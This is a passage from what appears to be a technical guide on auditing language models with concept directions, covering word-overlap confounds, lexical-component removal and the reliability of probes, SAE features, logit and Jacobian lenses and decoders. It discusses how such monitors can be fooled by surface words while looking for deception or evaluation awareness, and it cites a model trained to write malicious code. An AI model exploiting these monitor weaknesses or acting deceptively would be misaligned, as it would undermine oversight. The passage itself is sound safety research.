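$$\text{shared} = R^2_M + R^2_W - R^2_{M+W}$$

With the correlations above, meaning alone explains 0.25 of the variance, words alone explain 0.49, and both together explain 0.52. Only 0.03 is unique to meaning and 0.27 to words. The remaining 0.22 could belong to either, and no regression can divide it between them.

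The best way to shrink the shared part is to choose different items. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) did this in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, a study of how people and their brains represent scenes. They used three tables, one each for the actions a scene allows, the objects in it, and the features an image-recognition network computes from it. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories, then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations between the tables than any before it. In that set, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.26.

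Seven regressions (one for each table, each pair of tables and all three together) then split the variance in how people arranged the scenes by similarity. All three tables shared 8.4% of the explained variance, compared with 27.4% in an earlier study without this selection. The object table had a correlation of 0.16 with people's arrangements, but only 1.4% of the explained variance was unique to it.

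### Similarity that comes from the input

Researchers also use distance tables to compare two networks, and the inputs can make any two networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this in image networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that centres two tables of similarities and computes what amounts to a cosine between them.

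In the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy had only 0.95. The random networks can't have learned similar features. They scored high because similar pictures produce similar activations in almost any shallow network.

Cui and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the input's own similarity table. If $K$ is a network's table and $K^0$ the table for the raw inputs, the corrected table is

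$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

Deconfounded CKA removes the negative eigenvalues from two corrected tables, so that they remain valid similarity tables, and then compares them. Deconfounded RSA does the same subtraction with squared distances and then takes the rank correlation, which doesn't require removing negative eigenvalues. In the example, the correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair scores higher, as it should.

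An auditor can replace $K^0$ with a word-overlap table, but should add a constant term to the regression. The formula has no constant term, which is harmless when the similarities average zero. But distances are all positive, so without a constant the regression would subtract a multiple of $K^0$ from two lay tables even if both were unrelated to it, and the subtraction would make them look alike.

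In the text experiment, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the same task in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They measured each language's distance from English by how easily a classifier could tell its texts from the English ones. Copies trained on more distant languages should end up less similar to the original model. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.358 with this expected order, and deconfounded CKA had 0.924. The change is large, but it rests on only four languages, and repeating the training doesn't add more.

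Other gains were smaller. For predicting which image networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted pictures, the average rank correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. The correction also helped mainly in shallow layers. When Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from random pairs, deconfounded CKA succeeded every time in the first four of eight blocks and almost never in the last four. They suggest that the input's effect may no longer be simply additive in deeper layers. This is a concern for concept directions because auditors usually read them from the middle of a network.

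### Raw, word-only, residual and paraphrased text

Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026) compared several corrections on the same texts in *When Respondents Are Scarce*. They wanted to predict which questions in a questionnaire belong together from their wording. Their main questionnaire had 38 questions on nine topics, and they used a text-embedding model to compute the similarities between questions. They measured structure by the block contrast, which is the average similarity within topics minus the average between topics, divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities.

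| Similarity table | Block contrast, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Original text | 100% |
| Predicted from surface features alone | 82.9% |
| Original, with surface features regressed out | 63.3% |
| Original, without words found in at least half the questions | 85.1% |
| Average of 30 paraphrases per question | 83.7% |

The surface features included shared words, character sequences, opening words and length. These features alone reproduced most of the structure, but most of it also remained after they were regressed out. The percentages reproduced and remaining add up to more than 100 because each contrast is divided by the standard deviation of its own table. All five contrasts were well above what shuffled topic labels produced.

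Paraphrasing looks like the gentler correction, but it may remove less of the word overlap. Feng and colleagues banned the questionnaire's template phrases from the paraphrases but not its topic words, so thirty paraphrases of a question about trust could all contain "trust" or "confidence". Measuring word overlap again among the paraphrases would show how much remained.

On two public surveys, the paraphrased versions had 107% and 127% of the original contrast. Feng and colleagues think the contrast most likely rose because paraphrasing removed superficial overlap between topics. But averaging 30 versions also reduces noise, which would raise the contrast by itself. Using a single paraphrase per question would help separate these explanations.

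### Attention heads that keep a concept across formats

RSA can also locate the parts of a model that represent a concept the same way even when the wording changes. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) introduced this method, and the same researchers extended it in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026). The later study tested seven relations between words, such as antonyms and causes, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. Each prompt gave a few example pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete.

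For each attention head, Opiełka and colleagues computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that contains 1 if two prompts have the same relation and 0 if they don't, regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to get a concept vector. For comparison, they made function vectors from the heads that most affect the model's answer, which they found by transplanting head outputs between prompts.

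Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors clustered by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two methods shared no heads among their top 20 and six among their top 100. Concept vectors cluster better partly because the researchers selected their heads for this clustering. A third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format, so a head could get part of its score without being stable across formats. Scoring only pairs from different formats would be a stricter test.

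The steering results don't have this problem, because they come from separate prompts. Those prompts mixed antonyms with French translations, and steering was meant to make the model give the antonym. In a printed example with the word "salty", the function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively.

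Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects across the relations, and almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. A representation that persists when the format changes may therefore not be the main driver of the model's answer, which matters for an auditor who wants to claim that the model uses that representation.

The method can also show that a stable representation is missing. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.8 between prompts with the same relation in different languages, and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice prompts. They found no stable representation for "previous" and "next", where prompts instead clustered by familiar lists, such as weekdays, or by whether they contained words or letters.

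### Where the correction goes wrong

Forty concepts give 780 pairs, but each concept appears in 39 of them, so the pairs are not independent. A p-value that treats them as 780 independent observations would be far too small. The usual remedy is to shuffle the concepts in one table thousands of times, reordering its rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation after each shuffle.

Shuffling isn't enough when both tables follow some third factor. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, studied this in ecology, where researchers use the same procedure on distances between sites. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each vary smoothly across a map. With the smoothest variables and 50 sites, the false positive rate was 25 to 40% instead of the intended 5%, even with geographical distance partialled out. With 200 sites, it reached 55%.

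Shuffling breaks up the smooth pattern as well as any link between the two variables, so the shuffled correlations vary too little. A set of concepts could have the same problem if its meanings and activations both vary smoothly with topic. Shuffling only among concepts with similar vocabulary might help, but a second set of independently chosen concepts would be a better check.

Controlling for a confound removes only part of its effect if the confound is measured poorly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of the heat reduced the correlation only to 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Larger samples make it more common to mistake the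 remaining correlation for a real relationship, because they can detect smaller correlations.

Word-overlap tables are imperfect measures too, since they can miss inflections and stock phrases. Suppose a share $q$ of the variance in the word table reflects true overlap and the rest is unrelated error. The numerator of the partial correlation should then be $r_{LM} - r_{LW}\,r_{MW}/q$. In the worked example, this is 0.50 − 0.35/$q$, which is zero when $q$ is 0.70. Psychologists would often accept a questionnaire scale with that reliability, but here that much error in the word table would be enough to explain the entire partial correlation of 0.24.

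Regression also assumes that the effect of overlap is linear. Cui and colleagues found that nonlinear terms added little in one image network, but text may differ, since one shared "sorry" could matter more than ten shared prepositions. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) avoids this assumption. To check that models arranged their inputs by meaning and not just by output label, it dropped every pair with the same label and recomputed the correlation. An auditor could similarly drop all pairs of concepts whose texts share telltale words.

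Like masking, the correction can remove meaning along with the words, and how much it removes depends on the choice of word table. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses FastText and BERT similarities as lexical baselines. These are useful for comparison, but the underlying vectors contain a good deal of meaning, so regressing out these similarities would remove much more meaning than regressing out shared words. Measurement error makes the corrected value too high and lost meaning makes it too low, so an auditor can't treat it as either an upper or a lower limit.

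### Applying it to a set of concept directions

For an auditor's own directions, the analysis can go as follows:

1. Choose about 30 concepts or more, so that the meaning and word tables barely correlate. Include opposites that share vocabulary, such as lying and honesty, and related concepts whose texts use different words.
2. Choose the layer and token position with conflict texts, before looking at any distance table. Build each direction from several framings. *Context Is King* (2026) similarly averages over questions, commands and narratives so that no single phrasing determines the result.
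3. Use one minus the cosine between directions for the layer table. For the word table, compute the same distance between the differences in word frequency, $p_w - q_w$, since these are what a difference in means takes from the vocabulary. Add tables for length and character sequences.
4. Get the meaning ratings from people who see definitions of the concepts and not the contrast texts, so that the wording of the texts can't influence them.
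5. Report the raw correlation, the partial correlation and the unique and shared variance. Shuffle the concepts to get p-values, and correct for the number of layers if there are several. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) does this with 10,000 shuffles per layer.
6. Have a language model paraphrase all the contrast texts without their telltale words, then rebuild the directions and both tables. The layer should still match the meaning table.

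The choice of distance estimate and the choice of rank correlation can both change the outcome. Noise inflates distances, so a concept with few texts will look far from everything else. Schütt and colleagues recommend estimating the difference between two concepts in two independent parts of the data and taking the dot product of the estimates, so that the errors cancel on average. They also warn that the standard Spearman correlation favours tables with many ties, including any table made from yes-or-no labels. Kendall's $\tau_a$, another rank correlation, avoids this.

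The whole table can score well even when one direction is bad. In the 38-question survey, 83.7% of the contrast remained after paraphrasing overall, but only 23.9% remained for one of the nine topics. The auditor should therefore also correlate each concept's row of the layer table with its row of the meaning table, using the same correction for word overlap. The auditor should then test the directions with low correlations first, each on its own conflict texts.

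## Removing the word component from a direction

An auditor can deal with a word confound by rewriting the contrast texts, but those texts may not be available if the direction comes from a published paper or another company's monitor. The auditor can instead subtract the word component from the finished direction. The algebra is short, but the auditor has to know which directions represent words, and the subtraction can also remove some of the meaning.

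### The projection

Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The cleaned direction is

$$v' = v - UU^\top v$$

The entries of $U^\top v$ are how far $v$ extends along each unwanted direction, and multiplying by $U$ turns them into a vector to subtract. In the "sorry" example, where $v = 0.6m + 0.8s$ and $U$ is just $s$, subtracting it leaves $v' = 0.6m$. The readout for the spelling guide drops from 0.8 to 0, while the readout for the apology without "sorry" stays at 0.6.

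The vectors for several telltale words are rarely at right angles, so the auditor has to orthogonalise them before subtracting the projections of $v$ onto them. *From Geometry to Behavior* gives a formula that skips this step and subtracts the sum of the projections of $v$ onto each word's original vector. If two of those vectors were identical, the formula would subtract the same component twice and so reverse that component of $v$ instead of removing it.

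The auditor can apply the projection to the direction or to the activation $h$. Write $P = I - UU^\top$. Since $P$ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once,

$$(Pv) \cdot h = v \cdot (Ph) = (Pv) \cdot (Ph)$$

The dot product is therefore the same either way. The cosine isn't, because it also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, and each choice shortens a different one. Here are the results for $h = 4m + 3s$:

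| What the auditor cleans | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| The direction | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| The activation | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 2.4 | 1.0 |

If the auditor cleans only the direction, the word still affects the cosine by making the activation longer. A text with the same $4m$ component but no "sorry" would have a cosine of 1.0 instead of 0.8. An auditor who reports cosines should clean both vectors.

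The equality also holds only for activations recorded from an ordinary run. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) distinguishes between cleaning a steering vector before adding it and subtracting the unwanted directions from the activations at every layer and token while the model runs. Subtracting during the run changes what later layers compute, so it can test whether the model's output depends on the removed information. In both cases the paper computes a separate $U$ for each layer, because directions rotate between layers.

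### Subtracting the vectors of particular tokens

The simplest way to find $U$ is to look up the telltale words in the model's output weights. *From Geometry to Behavior* did this after steering with its analogy direction at twice the normal strength made Gemma repeat "imagine" 37 to 40 times in an answer. The output vector for "Imagine" accounted for about 10% of the direction's length. Removing the vectors of such tokens from the direction cut the repetitions to between 3 and 6. At normal strengths, the raw and cleaned directions worked about equally well.

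The cleaned direction was only 1 to 5% shorter, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the direction is 90 to 95% semantic. Length falls slowly as the overlap with the removed words grows, so a 5% loss is compatible with a cosine of 0.31 between those words and the original direction. The remainder could also contain other words. At three times the normal strength or more, the cleaned direction could make the model repeat "Okay" or "picture" instead.

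Output vectors represent words the model is about to write, so they suit steering better than reading. For a readout, the auditor needs directions estimated from activations at the layer and token position being read.

### Components of neutral text

Anthropic took a more general approach with its emotion vectors. It recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It then projected the top components, enough to explain 50% of the variance, out of the emotion vectors. This reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors.

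We would expect this smoothing, because a readout fluctuates on ordinary text to the extent that its direction overlaps with the directions in which the model's activations vary on that text, and the projection removes the directions with the most variation. The projection doesn't require a list of suspicious words, so it is useful when the auditor doesn't know what the confounds are.

*Reading Between The Lines* applied the same method with 250 neutral stories and 23 emotions. On held-out stories, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9, compared with 12 for guessing. The cleaned vectors evidently work, but this comparison doesn't include the raw vectors, so it can't show whether the cleaning helped.

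*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) makes that comparison. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to Anthropic's design and used them to extract the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma-2-27B. Projecting out the neutral components removed 18% of the vectors' variance. The correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.68 to 0.72, and that between the second axis and arousal ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Both gains are small for a comparison based on 45 emotions.

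Hollowell also built emotion vectors without running the model, by averaging the fixed embeddings of the tokens in each story and cleaning the results in the same way. These vectors are equivalent to the word counts of the embedding-layer direction $v_0$.

| Cleaned vectors | From embeddings alone | From layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity to the layer-31 table of cosines | 0.882 | 1.000 |
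| Correlation with rated pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with rated arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Vectors that contain only word identity therefore remain after the neutral cleaning and reproduce much of the arrangement found at layer 31. This is probably because neutral transcripts differ in topic and format. They seldom contain words like "trembling", so the directions for those words won't be among the top components.

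The layer-31 vectors may still track more than words. Related words already have similar embeddings, so an arrangement by meaning can start there, but most of the match with arousal appears only in later layers. Hollowell also found that in documents containing the name of a vector's emotion, the vector's peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. But the stories never used the emotion's name, so this result doesn't show how strongly the vectors respond to the words used in its place.

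### Differences between a word and its synonyms

To target word identity directly, Ait Hou and Hwa compared 62 words with their synonyms. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation on the synonym from that on the word. The two words mean roughly the same thing, so the difference should mostly reflect which word is present. They ran principal component analysis on the 62 differences and removed the top components from the MLP activations.

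The gap in the table below is the similarity between uses of one word in different senses minus the similarity between different words with the same sense. $R_{\text{lex}}$ is the lexical contribution ratio from the paper's main experiment. All values are averages over layers.

| Dimensions removed | Gap, GPT-2 | $R_{\text{lex}}$, GPT-2 | Gap, Pythia-1B | $R_{\text{lex}}$, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
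| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 dimensions, less than 1% of the activation space in either model, lowers $R_{\text{lex}}$ by 37 to 51%. Ait Hou and Hwa describe this as the reduction in the gap, but the gap itself falls by more, about 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 dimensions reverses the gap, so that a shared meaning adds more similarity than a shared word.

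They also write that the same-word similarity rose slightly and the synonym similarity fell, which they attribute to meaning that lies partly along word directions. But those changes would widen the gap. The sizes they report fit the table almost exactly in five of six cases if the signs are reversed. For GPT-2 at 50 dimensions, for example, 0.119 − 0.031 − 0.116 = −0.028. The synonyms therefore probably became more similar, as they should after a good correction.

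Some of this gain may be automatic. Fifty components almost fill the space spanned by 62 difference vectors, so removing them gives each word used to find the subspace nearly the same average activation as its synonym. Testing on other words would show how far the correction generalises. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried a version without human labels, replacing the synonyms with each word's nearest neighbours in GPT-2's embeddings. The new subspace overlapped the old one by only 0.19 to 0.25, which is some reason for caution, though the overlap for a random subspace would have been 0.026.

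To use this method on a concept direction, the auditor would have to repeat it in the residual stream with the telltale words from the contrast texts. For an apology direction, the auditor would pair sentences containing "sorry" with copies that use "apologetic" or "regretful" instead. The subtraction then removes what is particular to "sorry" and leaves what the three words share, which may still produce a high readout on a spelling guide that quotes "sorry".

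### Concept heads and token heads

The last approach uses the model's own attention heads. Feucht and colleagues found that some heads copy exact tokens and others copy whole words. The second group, which they call concept heads, carries meaning across languages. They took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

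Each head has a fixed matrix that determines what it takes from an activation and adds to the residual stream. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* adds up these matrices for the top 80 concept heads to get a concept transformation, and does the same with the token heads to get a token transformation. It then tests whether multiplying the activations by either transformation makes analogies work better. For instance, the activation for "Athens", minus "Greece", plus "China", should be closest to "Beijing".

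For capital cities, accuracy was 47% with raw activations and 80% with the concept transformation, about as good as the model's own answers after five examples. The token transformation did better on changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". According to the project's web page, its accuracy on these was around 80%, compared with around 30% for raw activations. Both transformations worked for plural nouns, since making a noun plural changes its meaning as well as its spelling, but only the token transformation worked for plural verbs.

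Building the transformations requires no labelled texts about the concept. With 80 heads, each matrix has full rank, so it stretches some directions and shrinks others but deletes none, which means it isn't a projection. The analogies still worked when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions, and an auditor who wants a true projection could do the same.

Keeping only 256 dimensions is a much bigger intervention than removing 20 of them. It assumes that the concept lies in the part of the space that concept heads use. That is plausible for "Beijing", because the researchers selected these heads for copying words and names, but less clear for an agent's intention to deceive, which no single word in the transcript needs to express. The transformation would also keep the meaning of "sorry" when the word appears in a spelling guide, because it separates a word's meaning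 from its spelling but not from how the word is used.

### What the subtraction costs

In the "sorry" example, the word vector was at right angles to the meaning vector, so removing it cost nothing. Suppose instead that $m$ and $s$ have a cosine of 0.5, which is reasonable if people often apologise by saying "sorry". Even a perfect direction, $v = m$, then loses something:

$$m' = m - 0.5s, \qquad |m'| = \sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$$

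| Text | Activation | Readout before | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology in other words | $m$ | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| A sincere "Sorry!" and nothing else | $s$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| A spelling guide that quotes "sorry" | $s$ | 0.5 | 0 |

The apology that uses other words is still easy to detect with a new threshold. The one-word apology now scores zero because its activation lies entirely along the direction that the auditor removed, so the cleaned readout can't distinguish it from a text with no apology.

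Small overlaps add up when $U$ has many columns. If $m$ has a cosine of 0.2 with each of 20 word directions at right angles to one another, removing them takes away 20 × 0.04 = 80% of its squared length and leaves a cleaned vector of length 0.45. Removing 20 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would take away about 0.5%. An auditor can compare the share removed with this chance level to judge how much the direction overlaps with the word subspace. The comparison doesn't show whether the overlap was vocabulary or meaning.

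More elaborate methods try to remove a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) does this by taking into account how activations vary across a dataset. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* uses the plain projection instead because it edits a single vector rather than a whole distribution of activations.

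*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE with a method called SPLICE, which also protects a second property. Let $z$ be the label to remove, $y$ the label to protect, and $\Sigma_{xz}$ and $\Sigma_{xy}$ their covariances with the activations. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance points along the difference in means. SPLICE looks for a matrix $P$ such that

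$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

If the two covariances point along $s$ and $m$, then $Ps = 0$ and $Pm = m$. The apology without the word "sorry" keeps its full score of 1.0. The one-word apology still gets 0, as it must under any method that sends $s$ to zero. If every apology in the data contains "sorry" and no other text does, the two covariances are the same vector, so no matrix can meet both conditions.

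### Can words and meanings be subtracted apart?

Removing the word component assumes that "sorry" adds the same vector in every context. If it adds one vector in an apology and another in a spelling guide, a single $s$ can't represent both. Statisticians call this dependence on context an interaction.

Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in all their models and treat word and meaning as additive. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, reach a less convenient conclusion. They took words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, from six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then split the average activation of word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

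$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the word's component in both classes, $\beta_c$ is the class's component for every word, and $\gamma_{ic}$ is the interaction, such as what is specific to "walk" as a verb. The interaction was almost zero at the embedding layer and grew with depth. For nouns and verbs in the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the word accounted for 67% of the structure, the class for 8% and the interaction for 25%.

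The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the parts are at right angles, two uses of the same word in the same sense share all of them, while uses that match only in word or only in sense share one part each. The interaction in Ait Hou and Hwa's similarities is then roughly the share of an activation's squared length that belongs to $\gamma$. Houghton and colleagues' 25% excludes whatever varies with the surrounding sentence. Their interaction is only 2 to 8% of all the variation in an activation.

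For an audit, though, the size of the interaction $\gamma$ should be compared with that of the class effect $\beta$, which a concept direction is meant to capture. In Pythia 1.4B, the interaction is about three times as large as the class effect for nouns and verbs, and about the same size for subjects and objects. Houghton and colleagues also removed the shared class direction and trained a separate probe for each word on what was left. These probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, so removing one shared direction doesn't remove the property.

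More encouragingly, Houghton and colleagues found that less than 1% of the word effect lay along the class direction, so the two main effects are close to orthogonal. But that figure measures how much of the word effect an auditor would lose by removing the class direction. The auditor needs to know how much of the class direction lies inside the subspace of all the words. Houghton and colleagues don't report this share because a subspace that large overlaps with almost any direction by chance.

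Parts of speech are also very different from concepts like deception or fear, so the exact proportions may not hold for those concepts. I still expect some interaction, because in the same study even small networks trained on an artificial language with purely additive structure often learned an interaction.

Suppose the auditor estimates the word component $s$ from texts that merely quote "sorry" and removes it from the direction. Those texts then score zero, but the interaction, which is whatever "sorry" adds only in real apologies, stays in the direction. Apologies that use the word will therefore tend to score higher than equally sincere ones that don't, so the cleaning does more to prevent false alarms than misses.

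### Checking a cleaned direction

The conflict test is the most informative check. On word-only texts, the cleaned readout should fall to the level of ordinary texts with neither the word nor the concept, and on concept-only texts it should stay well above that level. The auditor should report both results before and after cleaning, set a new threshold for the cleaned readout, and not use the test texts to find $U$. The subtraction has worked if only the word-only scores fall, but if both sets of scores fall, it has removed the concept along with the word.

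As a control, the auditor can remove the same number of dimensions estimated from words that are equally common but don't distinguish the two sets of contrast texts. If this improves the conflict scores just as much, the gain comes from removing general noise, as with the neutral components. The auditor can also re-estimate the word direction from new sentences and check that its cosine with the cleaned direction is near zero. A large cosine would mean that $U$ overfitted the sentences used to estimate it.

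When the auditor controls the contrast texts, rebuilding them is usually better than projection because it doesn't require deciding which dimensions represent words. Rebuilding is the only sound option when the word and the concept always occur together in the available texts. It is also safer when the projection removes a large share of the direction, or when two reasonable ways of finding $U$ produce cleaned directions that rank the conflict texts differently.

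## Which readouts can support an audit claim

Auditors read transcripts using concept directions, features from sparse autoencoders, lists of words computed from an activation, and decoders that describe an activation in sentences. Word identity affects each of these readouts differently, so the audit claims a high reading can support depend on which readout produced it.

### How words get into each instrument

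| Instrument | What the auditor sees | How a word can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One number per token or text | Any word more common in one set of contrast texts enters the direction |
| Trained linear probe | One number per token or text | Training puts weight on whichever words separate the labelled texts |
| SAE feature | The strength of a learned feature with a short label | The feature may respond to every sense of a word, whatever its label suggests |
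| Logit lens | A ranked list of tokens | Near the output, the list mostly predicts the next word |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | A token may rank high as part of a phrase or because the model may soon write it |
| Natural-language decoder | A sentence or paragraph | The decoder may build a plausible story around one word |

The first two instruments measure a concept the auditor chose in advance. The last three produce words for any activation, so they are useful for finding what to test. But it is easy to read too much into a word they produce when that word appears in the file.

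### Detection accuracy is close to that of word counts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these instruments on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from SAE feature labels, and each method was trained on 144 examples per concept. The test set included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense, much like the word-only texts of a conflict test. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and are higher for outputs that express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently.

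| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means beats word counts by only 0.028. Wu and colleagues say that word counts exploit statistical biases in model-written text, and the design has an obvious one, since GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples while Gemma, the model under study, wrote the ordinary negatives. A readout that detects only GPT-4o mini's style could therefore separate the two. GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives, so they avoid this problem, but the main results pool both kinds of negatives.

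Activations have a clearer advantage over word counts when the concept is rare, as it usually is in monitoring. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, which left about 1% of the texts positive, and computed F1, which is high only if a detector catches most positives and raises few false alarms. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference in means and from 0.881 to 0.529 for word counts.

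The two SAE rows use the same dictionary of features. Choosing the feature by its score on labelled texts, instead of by its label, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" should therefore test it on labelled texts before drawing conclusions from it. Wu and colleagues note that the labels are skewed towards token-level concepts. Words are good evidence for such concepts, so the ranking may not hold for deception or evaluation awareness.

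### Reading an activation as a list of words

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to it, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of their average effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

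$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ would change the final residual stream at $t'$, which is the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts, and $W_U$ is the matrix of output weights. A token ranks high if activations like this one generally make the model more likely to write it, now or later.

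Words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output are the most informative. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readout lists included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the transcript. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". An auditor can apply the same standard by crossing out every token in the transcript, along with its variants and the likely next words. The remaining words aren't direct copies of the crossed-out ones, though they can still come from association with them.

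The Jacobian lens's token lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and become next-word predictions in the last few layers. They also contain only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The lens ranks "black" eighth, but that entry would look the same for "black hole" and "black coffee".

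Gong and colleagues have the model complete such fragments into candidate phrases, then compare each phrase's activation with the one under study. Starting from the Jacobian lens, this method put the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of 2,400 prompts, averaged over five models. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8% across the models and the two lenses they tried. A concept's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

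The words in a readout also depend heavily on the model. Scherbakov and colleagues applied the logit lens to their concept directions in three models. The similarities between concepts ranked almost the same way in each model, with a median rank correlation of 0.987. But of all the words on two models' top-20 lists for the same concept, only about 3% were on both.

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the token the model itself would write next, at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, where it should have had the advantage. Fitting it on more data didn't help, although the larger fit used only 150 text sequences.

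The failure doesn't refute the results on Claude, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the logit lens works unusually well on it. It does mean an auditor has to validate the lens on the model under audit. The same experiment exposed a word confound in the scoring. Both lenses include a term that favours common tokens, and removing it moved the logit lens's typical rank for the right token at the first layer from 43 to 910. A simplified Jacobian lens appeared to perform best at seven layers, although its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as a comma. The auditor should count how often a word appears in the lists for unrelated transcripts before treating it as a finding.

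### Decoders that write descriptions

A natural-language decoder is itself a language model, so it can write a full phrase where a lens would list fragments. But language models are also good at making a little information sound like a lot. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains.

Anthropic used such a decoder for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the card, the decoder may confabulate, but consistent mentions of a concept across positions count as solid evidence. Consistency helps against random errors but much less against a word confound, because attention can carry the word "fake" to every later position, where the decoder will repeat the same mistake. A better check is to decode a second transcript that contains the word without the concept.

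### One effect, three instruments

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) includes an experiment with this kind of control. The model has to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison prompt, it has to write the same sentence and *not* think about aquariums. Since both prompts contain the word, its presence can't explain a difference in the readout between them.

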